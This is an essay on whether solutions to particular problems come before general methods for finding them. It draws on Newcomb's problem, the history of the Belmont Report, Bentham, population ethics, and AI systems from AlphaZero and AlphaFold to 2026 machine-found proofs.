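The main reply is that our verdicts may respond to good reasons that we can't yet put into words. The author accepts that this could happen but doubts that it happens often enough to rely on. We soon find the reasons that are easy to state, so we get quick feedback on them, but we get very little on reasons that take years to find. Nobody has shown that philosophers' verdicts predict those well. The author would take a well-designed study of this seriously, and remarks that it is hard to think of many examples.

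The problem of points may be a case where a correct answer came before the method for finding it. Tartaglia was rightly sure that the winner of one early game should not get the whole pot, but he couldn't say why. The reason, that a fair division depends on the games still to come, took another century to be accepted. Savage's experience with the lottery tickets points the other way, since he decided that his first verdict was a mistake once he saw what it implied.

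Anyone can also check Tartaglia's verdict by playing out the rest of a match from 2–1 a few hundred times. The leader wins about three-quarters of the time, which matches 48 coins out of 64. Yudkowsky proposed a similar test for Newcomb's problem. He thought philosophers should look at which agents "walk away with huge heaps of money" instead of consulting their intuitions about what is reasonable.

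But both sides already agree that people who take one box usually end up richer. Those who take both say this is because the predictor rewards a certain kind of person before the choice is made, and that anyone facing the boxes would still get $1,000 more by taking both. Counting the money also doesn't always favour Yudkowsky's side, since in the game with three agents the causal agent is the one that gets 6.

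## Ethics: judgments about cases and general principles

People who disagree about Newcomb's problem at least agree on who ends up richer, but moral disagreements often involve no such measurable outcome. A historian who dates the solution of a moral problem is usually dating when most people came to agree, and people have agreed on many moral answers that almost everyone now rejects. If judgments about cases came before general principles, those judgments may have been only shared prejudices.

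### The National Commission

The best-known example of judgments coming before principles is from medical research. In 1972 journalists revealed that US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for decades to study the disease. Partly in response, Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in 1974. Congress asked the eleven commissioners to identify the ethical principles behind research on people and to recommend rules for particular groups, such as children and prisoners.

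Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the Commission, described its meetings in *Equity and Principles* (Toulmin, 1982). Five commissioners were scientists and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. The commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. One onlooker had expected to see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote". They disagreed when they explained the reasons for their recommendations, with Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin thought they were surer of their recommendations, for example about consent for research on five-year-olds, than of any principle meant to justify them.

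Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, gave a similar account in a 1998 talk, *The Birth of the Belmont Report*. He said the commissioners believed in principles but "worked as casuists", meaning they reasoned by comparing new cases with settled ones.

The Commission's statement of principles, the Belmont Report, came out in 1979, four years after its first recommendations. That looks like an object-first case, but the Commission's own documents complicate the order:

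| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1975 | The Commission submits its first report, on research on fetuses, with interim principles |
| February 1976 | The commissioners choose three principles at a four-day retreat |
| 1977 | The Commission publishes its report on children |
| September 1978 | The Commission sends the Belmont Report to the President |
| April 1979 | The health department publishes it for comment |

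The first report, *Research on the Fetus* (1975), already contained general principles requiring researchers to avoid or minimise harm, treat people fairly and obtain informed consent. The commissioners called these principles interim because Congress had made them report before they could study the subject properly.

The commissioners also disagreed in the opposite way from the one Toulmin described. Their deliberations, reprinted in *National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (Louisell, 1976), record "basic agreement" on a principle of equality, that a fetus deserves the same protection whether or not the woman plans an abortion. But they disagreed about how to apply it. Some would have banned any procedure on a fetus before an abortion that they would not allow on a fetus the woman meant to carry to term. Others pointed out that a drug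 might do no harm within two weeks but cause an injury after two months, so the risk would be lower if the abortion came first. David Louisell, a law professor on the Commission, wrote a dissent that appears in its full report.

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who wrote most of the Belmont Report, joined the staff after the retreat. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 interview for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), he recalled that the commissioners had already agreed on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. When he asked the staff director what these meant, the director said he wasn't sure the commissioners knew, but "it's your job to find out". Beauchamp talked to the commissioners and staff and kept checking his drafts against the Commission's reports on particular topics.

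The report on children influenced Beauchamp most, as he explained in *Children and Clinical Research* (Beauchamp, 2006). For about a year, the commissioners were stuck on whether researchers could expose children to more than minimal risk in a study that would not benefit them. The majority eventually said yes, if the extra risk was minor, the procedures were similar to ones the children had already experienced, and the study was likely to produce important knowledge about their condition. Two of the eleven dissented, objecting both to the conclusion and to justifying it by the research's usefulness to others.

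The names of the principles came early, but much of their content came from work on cases. This supports a weaker version of Toulmin's account, in which cases and principles developed together. The final documents can give a different impression. The first of the Commission's reports on particular topics came before the retreat, although an HHS history page, *Belmont Report*, describes the principles as the basis for those reports.

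The three principles also do not amount to a method. *The Belmont Report* (1978) states that they cannot always resolve particular problems "beyond dispute". Toulmin told HHS in 2004 that the commissioners had not thought enough about how to balance them in practice. When an interviewer asked Jonsen how long it took to realise that they would end up with a few principles, he replied that they had ended up with 15 very long reports (*Albert Jonsen*).

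Beauchamp doubts that anyone can reason from cases alone. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), he imagines that one person will die without another's bone marrow. However many facts we add, we can't conclude that the second person ought to donate without a general premise about when people ought to help. He thinks settled cases seem to need no such premise only because we already accept the values behind them.

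This is a good argument that judgments *depend* on something general, but it doesn't show that people can state the general principle first. Euclid relied on a rule about equality that logicians took centuries to express properly. The commissioners may likewise have relied on principles that none of them had put into words.

### Bentham's conclusions

Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, is the best example of someone who started with a general principle and then used it to judge cases. Under his principle of utility, we should judge actions and laws by how they affect the happiness of everyone involved. Others had proposed similar principles, but Bentham applied his to one law after another, even when the result was shocking.

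In about 1785 Bentham applied the principle of utility to sex between men, which English courts could punish with death. He could find no harm to the men, since both consented. Some people feared that the practice made men weak, but he pointed out that it had been common among Greek and Roman soldiers. Others feared that it would reduce the population. Bentham replied that if this justified burning the men alive, celibate monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire. He accepted that many people found the act disgusting, but asked what that had to do with the man who did it. He wrote that he had tormented himself for years looking for a reason to punish such men so severely, but "upon the principle of utility I can find none".

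Bentham never published the essay, which first appeared in full in 1978. Parliament abolished the death penalty for the offence in 1861 and partly legalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967.

In a book published in 1789, Bentham argued that our treatment of animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He still thought killing them for food was acceptable. Parliament passed its first law against cruelty to farm animals in 1822.

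Bentham may have reached these answers through his principle, or he may have already held them. His account of looking for a reason to punish and failing to find one suggests that the principle largely led him to them, though he may have exaggerated his struggle. Other people reached similar conclusions without it. In 1776 the clergyman Humphry Primatt argued from Christian mercy that cruelty to animals is wrong. In 1791 French legislators left sodomy out of their new criminal code, without having seen Bentham's manuscript.

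It is harder to say that Bentham's answers were *correct* without grading him by our own opinions. We can check some of his factual claims. The population of France kept growing after 1791, for example, so at least one of the feared harms did not follow. But that would not persuade someone who thought the act was wrong in itself. Many people with other moral theories now agree with him, but they grew up in the same societies, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

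A fair test of the principle of utility would also include the conclusions that most people now reject. In manuscripts from the 1770s, Bentham argued that torture could sometimes be justified. In the 1790s he proposed that a private company should run a national network of workhouses, where poor children would work to pay for their keep. If we credit the principle with the conclusions we like and blame Bentham for the others, it will look more reliable than it is. A general principle clearly produced new answers in these cases, but we have to make our own moral judgments to decide how many of them were right.

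### Slavery

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They argued that the golden rule applies to people of every colour and descent. They also asked whether slaves didn't have as much right to fight for their freedom as their masters had to keep them enslaved. The Quakers' yearly meeting declined to decide the matter, and Quakers in the region did not begin expelling members who refused to free their slaves until 1776.

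The Germantown protest against slavery came a year before John Locke published his theory of natural rights and a century before Bentham published his principle of utility. Locke's theory did not lead him to oppose slavery in practice. He had helped write a constitution for Carolina that gave masters absolute power over their slaves, and had invested in a slave-trading company. But the Germantown settlers did have a general idea to guide their judgment, the golden rule, which was already ancient and worked as a heuristic.

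Historians disagree about why slavery ended, but few mainly credit a new moral theory. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still profitable, and he emphasised mass public campaigns. Christopher Brown (2006) argues that losing the American colonies made opposition to slavery a way for Britain to restore its moral reputation.

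Among philosophers, Kwame Anthony Appiah (2010) argues that the moral case against slavery was familiar long before abolition, and that what changed was people's sense of honour. Elizabeth Anderson (2014) gives more credit to social movements, including resistance by enslaved people, which forced others to take their claims seriously. On any of these accounts, the long delay after 1688 is a poor measure of how hard the moral question was, and many of those who gave the wrong answer were profiting from slavery.

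### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, gave the best-known account of how judgments and principles can correct each other. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts with *considered judgments*, which people make calmly, confidently and without a stake in the outcome. One example is the judgment that religious persecution is unjust. He then looks for principles that explain these judgments. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

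Suppose someone proposes that doctors should always do whatever saves the most lives. A surgeon could then kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people are so sure this is wrong that they would change the principle.

Judgments about cases can also change. In 1803 the physician Thomas Percival wrote that a doctor should not tell patients a truth that might kill them. Doctors in many countries now think patients have a right to know. Arras's *Principles and Particularity* (1994) attributes this change to a long struggle in which the principle of respecting patients' choices gained ground against the older aim of protecting them.

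Judgments often come first in time on this view, because we need something to begin with. But a principle they helped to support can later overturn them, so they aren't a fixed foundation. Rawls took the idea partly from Nelson Goodman, who thought we justify rules of logic in a similar way. Logicians did something like this when they kept arithmetic and changed Frege's axioms.

Arras describes how medical ethicists moved towards this view. In the 1970s many hoped to derive answers from general theories, but after more than two thousand years philosophers still hadn't agreed on one, and doctors couldn't wait. Beauchamp and James Childress's popular 1979 textbook relied on a few principles instead. It included a chart in which theories justified principles, principles justified rules, and rules justified judgments about cases. By the 1994 edition, Beauchamp and Childress had adopted reflective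 equilibrium.

The main weakness of reflective equilibrium is that two people can start with different judgments, make each set fully consistent, and still disagree. Looking for inconsistencies can expose mistakes, but it won't expose prejudices that are consistent with each other. The same problem arises when philosophers use cases to choose between decision theories.

### Could there be no method to find?

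Moral particularists think that people can make sound moral judgments that don't depend on general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a fact that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. The fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I learn that you stole the book from a library.

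A better principle, such as returning things to their rightful owners, also has exceptions. Plato's example was a friend who lends you a weapon and asks for it back after going mad. We could add a clause for that too, but particularists doubt that the list of exceptions ever ends. Arras raises the related problem that someone has to decide which exceptions to write into a principle, and this takes the same kind of judgment that the principle was supposed to replace.

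Drawing on the legal historian Peter Stein, Toulmin writes that for about three hundred years, Roman priests settled disputes without having to cite general rules or even give reasons. Rules became important as the city grew. Junior judges, whom people trusted less, had to be consistent, law students needed something to learn, and officials had to reconcile Roman law with the customs of conquered peoples. On this account, Romans adopted rules because they were easier to teach and apply consistently, not because they gave better answers.

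The early system worked because the judges and the public had similar ideas of fairness, so the priests may have been following principles that nobody needed to state. In *Are Principles Ever Properly Ignored?*, Hanson agrees with Beauchamp that people who think they can reason about ethics without principles may misunderstand what their own approach requires. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) similarly argue that if right actions had no pattern in common, it would be hard to explain how children learn to judge new cases from a limited number of examples.

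Particularists can answer that children learn moral judgment as a skill, much as they learn to recognise faces, and that the pattern behind it may be too complicated to write down as principles. If so, people will keep making moral judgments without ever finding a method for them. Dai's project would also be harder in ethics. Someone might still describe how people exercise the skill, but not with a short list of rules.

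### Population ethics

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Many philosophers have firm judgments about particular cases, but they have not found a principle that fits all of those judgments.

The simplest principle is to add up everyone's welfare. Suppose a life at 100 is excellent and a life at 1 is barely worth living. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people at 1 have twice as much, so on this principle their world is better. Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

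Averaging welfare avoids this but has a worse implication. If 100 people each have a welfare of 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to about 95.5. On the average principle, adding one person in agony is therefore better than adding ten people with good lives.

Parfit also showed that we can reach the repugnant conclusion without adding up welfare at all:

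1. Start with 100 people at 100.
2. Add 100 people at 1. Their lives are worth living and nobody else loses anything, so this doesn't seem worse.
3. Now put all 200 people at 51. The average was 50.5, so this is both higher on average and perfectly equal, and it seems better.

If we keep doubling the population and levelling welfare in the same way, after ten rounds there are 102,400 people at about 2.1. Each step looked acceptable, but most people think the end is much worse than the beginning. Parfit hoped for a theory that would avoid all these problems, and admitted he hadn't found one.

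The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several sets of plausible conditions cannot all hold. Roughly, a 2011 version requires that:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. Making one person slightly worse off can be acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
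3. Making one person slightly better off can't justify reducing any number of other lives from excellent to barely worth living.
4. There is some number of people in misery whom it would never be better to add than people whose lives are worth living.
5. Adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some people in misery together with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

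No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions unless it is circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The philosopher Larry Temkin takes seriously the possibility that "better than" can be circular. Most others who work on these problems would rather give up one of the conditions, but they disagree about which.

When certain elliptic curves ruled out one kind of cohomology, Grothendieck could trust those examples and look for another kind. In population ethics, by contrast, if a consistent ranking of populations exists, at least one of the judgments philosophers would use to test it must be wrong.

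In 2021, twenty-nine researchers with different views on population ethics signed a statement that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. If most philosophers come to agree, a future historian might write that they solved the problem in the twenty-first century, even if they only decided which judgment to give up and discovered nothing that Parfit didn't know in 1984.

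## Machine learning: hand-built solutions before systems that learn to produce them

We can't easily tell whether Newton and Leibniz needed the older results about areas, because we can't observe what they would have done without those results. Machine learning allows a more direct test because the builders of a learning system decide what to give it. We can list what it received from people and sometimes test how well it performs with less.

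In the main cases, people solved the object-level problems first. They wrote strong chess programs, measured the shapes of proteins and designed learning rules before anyone built a system that could learn to do the same work. The later methods did not always depend on these earlier solutions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that people had already measured, but the chess program AlphaZero learned nothing from earlier chess programs.

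### Chess from the rules alone

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs of the same kind kept improving for two decades. One of them, Stockfish, won the top computer championship in 2016. These programs scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had chosen, such as the number of pieces, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. Programmers tuned the weights partly by hand. If a pawn is worth 1 and having both bishops is worth 0.5, for example, a player who is a pawn down but has the only pair of bishops scores −0.5. The programs searched millions of positions a second for the best line of play.

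Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, which has none of these features. It uses a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The adjustable values start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats five steps:

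1. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game. Before each move it explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has not yet explored much.
2. It chooses a move according to how much it explored each one.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the result, and its move probabilities closer to the share of exploration that each move received.
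5. The next games use the adjusted network.

Suppose the network estimates a position at 0.2 for White and gives a knight move a probability of 10 per cent. The search spends 60 per cent of its effort on that move, and White goes on to win. Training pushes the estimate from 0.2 towards 1, the value of a win, and the probability from 10 per cent towards 60. One game is weak evidence, since White may have won because Black blundered later, but such accidents tend to average out over millions of games. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the improved network makes the next search better.

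The rules of chess can be used to check the outcome of a game, because a few lines of code can detect checkmate even if nobody knows how to play well. The rules don't show whether a particular move was good, but knowing who won was enough for AlphaZero to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although the team used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the twelve most common human openings on its own. Some chess programmers thought the match conditions were unfair to Stockfish, but in a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

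People still designed AlphaZero's search algorithm, network and training procedure. AlphaZero generalizes a Go program whose predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from databases of human games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. The team stopped using human games only after AlphaGo had succeeded. Those games, which supplied accepted answers, may therefore have helped the researchers find a method that doesn't use them.

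In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the chess program. The network had learned by imitating scores from the older, hand-built version, and the developers removed the last of the hand-built scoring in 2024. Stockfish's network therefore needed the earlier solution, unlike another learned system for the same game.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of its amino acids cheaply, but measuring its shape can take months or years. In 1958, John Kendrew and his colleagues published the first three-dimensional structure of a protein, myoglobin, which they had determined using X-rays. By the time DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, the public archive of protein structures held roughly 170,000 entries.

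Researchers had long hoped to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes two approaches. Some groups modelled a new protein on similar ones with known structures, while others tried to work out the shape from physics and chemistry. The second approach did not, in principle, need solved examples, but neither approach worked well for difficult proteins.

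Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structures in a regular competition called CASP. Competitors receive the sequences of proteins whose structures other groups are still measuring, so they can't copy a published answer. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, combines the archive with the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, because otherwise they would no longer fit together. Positions that change together are therefore likely to be neighbours. In training, the network predicted structures in the archive, and the training algorithm adjusted it to reduce the difference between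 each prediction and the measured structure.

To score a prediction, CASP's assessors lay it over the measured structure and find the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of the right place. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 70, 95, 99 and 100 per cent would score 91. *Where to From Here?* reports that in the 2020 competition AlphaFold 2 scored above 90, about as accurate as a laboratory measurement, on roughly 70 per cent of the targets. It had 244.0 points on the competition's combined ranking and the runner-up had 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

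AlphaFold then predicted a very large number of unknown protein structures. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied it to nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Laboratory structures covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in these proteins at the time, and AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58 per cent. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3, released the same year, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. In 2026, biologists still rely on laboratory measurements to train systems like these and to check surprising predictions.

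Protein structure prediction is a clear case of object-level solutions coming first, and AlphaFold needed those solutions. Rothman (2023) writes in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold was built on "decades of experimental protein structure determination", along with earlier statistical methods. DeepMind could not copy what it had done for chess, because a predicted protein shape has no easy test like checkmate. Checking a prediction usually requires measuring the real protein's shape.

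### Learning rules that a machine found

AlphaZero is an example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, such as winning a game. The designers of such a program have to specify a learning rule, which determines how the program changes after each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) points out that researchers had found these rules by hand over many years.

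One common rule compares successive predictions. Suppose a program playing a video game predicts that it will score 50 more points. It makes a move, gains 10 points and now predicts another 60. The earlier prediction should have been about 70, so the rule raises it part of the way, perhaps to 52. DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013, used a rule of this kind to learn to play Atari games from screen images.

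Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) built a system called DiscoRL to find a learning rule automatically. They replaced the usual equations with a neural network, the *meta-network*, which reads a program's predictions and rewards and sets targets for how it should change. The meta-network also starts out random, so at first it is a useless learning rule. The discovery process has two levels:

1. Many programs play different games, and each changes according to the targets from the meta-network.
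2. An outer algorithm estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved the programs' results, and makes that change.

After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new programs. Each program also produces extra numbers with no assigned meaning, so that the discovery process can determine how they are used. Some of these numbers turned out to indicate that a large reward was coming.

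The team first ran the process on 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule outperformed the best hand-made rules on those games, including those in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also did well on two sets of games that the process had not used. The team then ran the process with those sets added, which produced a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. Performance improved as the process used more games and more varied ones.

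Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, independently compared Disco103 with DQN, a much older rule, on a much smaller scale. With small networks on six tasks, Disco103 beat DQN on two and lost on four. This result is less impressive, although Disco103 was developed with larger networks that learn from images.

The process that found DiscoRL's rule relied on earlier human work, although the rule itself started out random and was not learned by imitating DQN or any other hand-made rule. People designed the games and their scores, and the outer algorithm is a hand-made learning method. The programs also make some conventional predictions, such as the value of each action, which earlier researchers had found useful.

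Gaspard tried to replace the human-designed games with ones generated by random neural networks, which determine the next state and the reward from the player's action. The discovered rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, but scored below DQN on all six that people had designed. On LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, programs using the rule averaged 47 points, against 188 for DQN. This was a single run with less than a hundredth of the experience used to discover DiscoRL's Atari rule, so the poor results could be due to the generated games or to the limited experience.

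Even in this experiment, a hand-made rule helped select the games. Gaspard kept a random game only if programs using Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, learned to beat simple strategies such as repeating the same move. Without a test like this, many of the random games might have offered nothing to learn.

### AlphaEvolve and the systems of 2026

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed program. A language model suggests changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the system bases further suggestions on the promising programs. The starting program can be very crude, but the user must already know how to score an answer.

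Its best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If we treat a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 grid of smaller matrices, we can apply his method twice, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

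AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications of complex numbers, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. This was the first improvement in 56 years on methods that, like Strassen's, people can apply repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. The search used a way of describing such methods, familiar since Strassen's work, that turns the problem into breaking a three-dimensional array of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible, but it did not start from his 49-multiplication solution.

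The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was impressed by the variety of successes but thought the range of suitable problems was still "remarkably narrow". He also noted in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the team hadn't reported how much human time or how many attempts the results took.

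*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They learned what to ask for by looking at unsatisfactory answers, and didn't have to solve the problem themselves first.

Several projects in 2026 began with good hand-made algorithms. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve CFR+, a 2014 algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. They scored algorithms by how much players could gain by switching to their best replies, which is zero for a perfect set of strategies. The new algorithm had the lowest score on 15 of 18 games, including games outside the four it had trained on.

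Researchers then improved it by testing which parts mattered and keeping only three, including a rule that ignores the first 500 rounds when averaging the strategies. On a typical unfamiliar game, the simpler version scored about a quarter lower than the original, where lower is better. It did several times worse on the four training games, so the researchers had removed much that was useful only for those games.

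Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDISCOVER*, provide a more direct test of whether a good hand-made solution still matters. Their system uses a language model to rewrite learning rules, and it improved the average score on all 26 combinations of rule and task. For SAC, a hand-made rule often used to control simulated robots, the median gain was 39.8 per cent when the search began with the team's own plain version. It was only 2.6 per cent on the nine tasks where the search began with strong open-source code. The scores for five simulated robots show how the starting points compare:

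| Robot | Plain version after search | Strong version before search | Strong version after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Ant | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Hopper | 2,781 | 2,361 | 2,833 |
| Walker2d | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
| Humanoid | 5,281 | 5,166 | 5,644 |

For HalfCheetah and Ant, the strong version scored higher before any search than the plain version did after it. For Walker2d and Humanoid, the plain version started behind, but after the search it scored higher than the strong version had at the start. For Hopper, the plain version was already slightly ahead before any search. Each score is an average of only three training runs, and some varied widely, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. Still, for four of the five robots, starting the search from the strong version led to a higher final score.

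The newest example, from November 2026, also began with existing algorithms. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, report that teams of AI agents improved several well-known quantum algorithms and cut the computing resources needed for one fusion energy calculation by a factor of 11.8. The researchers verified the solutions with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

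### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems. This helps at first, but progress then slows, and more general methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake these systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks researchers should build systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

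This resembles Dai's worry in 2009 that an AI given a finished decision theory would be stuck with its designers' mistakes. But in Sutton's account, systems with built-in knowledge still come first, and general methods outperform them later.

AlphaZero, which learned three different games with almost the same settings, fits Sutton's claim well. But it is less clear what counts as a general method. Sutton treats Deep Blue as a victory for search over human knowledge of chess, whereas Silver and colleagues group it with the programs that relied on hand-built features. Both descriptions are fair, since Deep Blue combined a huge search with a scoring system full of expert knowledge. But when the same program can be put in either group, it is easy to make history fit the lesson.

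The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that people had moved the human ingenuity in these systems elsewhere rather than removed it. For example, networks that recognise images apply the same small filters everywhere in a picture. Their designers built this in because they knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. A network that had to learn this itself would need far more computing.

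Sutton's examples also differ in how much they depend on answers from people. Go programs can learn from self-play, but the speech and vision systems he had in mind learned mostly from recordings that people had transcribed and pictures that people had labelled. Their builders no longer had to specify how to recognise a word or a cat, but they still needed an enormous number of correct answers, as did AlphaFold's builders.

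So far, chess only partly fits Sutton's lesson. Since 2020 Stockfish has won most of the top computer championships, often against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish now scores positions with a neural network, but its search still contains many rules that people devised for chess and tested one by one. Sutton could answer that a more general program will eventually overtake it. His claim is about the long run and has no date attached, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

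## AI proofs of open problems: a general solver before the answers

AlphaZero can play only board games, and AlphaEvolve needs someone to write a new scoring program for each problem. In 2026, researchers used much more general AI systems to prove results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so these proofs are the best recent evidence that a general method can come before the solutions it finds.

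A single unreleased OpenAI model produced hundreds of proofs of open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the company's October release, lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related fields. One shows that five colours are not enough to colour a plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only four colours.

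### How a machine learns to prove theorems

Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a proof-checking program. Its small core confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Checking a proof this way takes far less work than finding one, and the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

Lean also tracks what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One command splits this into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 2(2k² + k), which is even. If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1), which is also even. When no goals are left, the proof is complete.

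DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to choose such commands. Its training is unusually well documented, in a paper that Nature published in November 2025, according to the timeline on Lean's website. It had four main stages:

1. A neural network learned to predict text from a large collection of computer code and mathematical writing.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people had written in Lean.
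3. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the training algorithm reinforced the choices that led to proofs Lean accepted.

The last stage resembles AlphaZero's training, with Lean in place of the rules of chess. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could practise on them anyway, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement.

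For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest. It took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. Together with a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

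AlphaProof therefore had both a checker and solved examples, and people keep adding to the examples. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians wrote a proof of the prime number theorem in Lean. The theorem was already more than a century old, but anyone can now reuse the smaller results they proved along the way.

The systems behind the 2026 results are more general than AlphaProof, and their makers may have trained them differently. But they are also language models that learned from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics.

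### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard way to estimate this is to add up 1/log n for every whole number n from 2 to a million, which gives about 78,627, or 129 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error is less than about 550, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in a different form, as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

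On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

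A checker like this is useful only if the statement is right, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that had already produced a formal statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude had a fixed target that others had examined.

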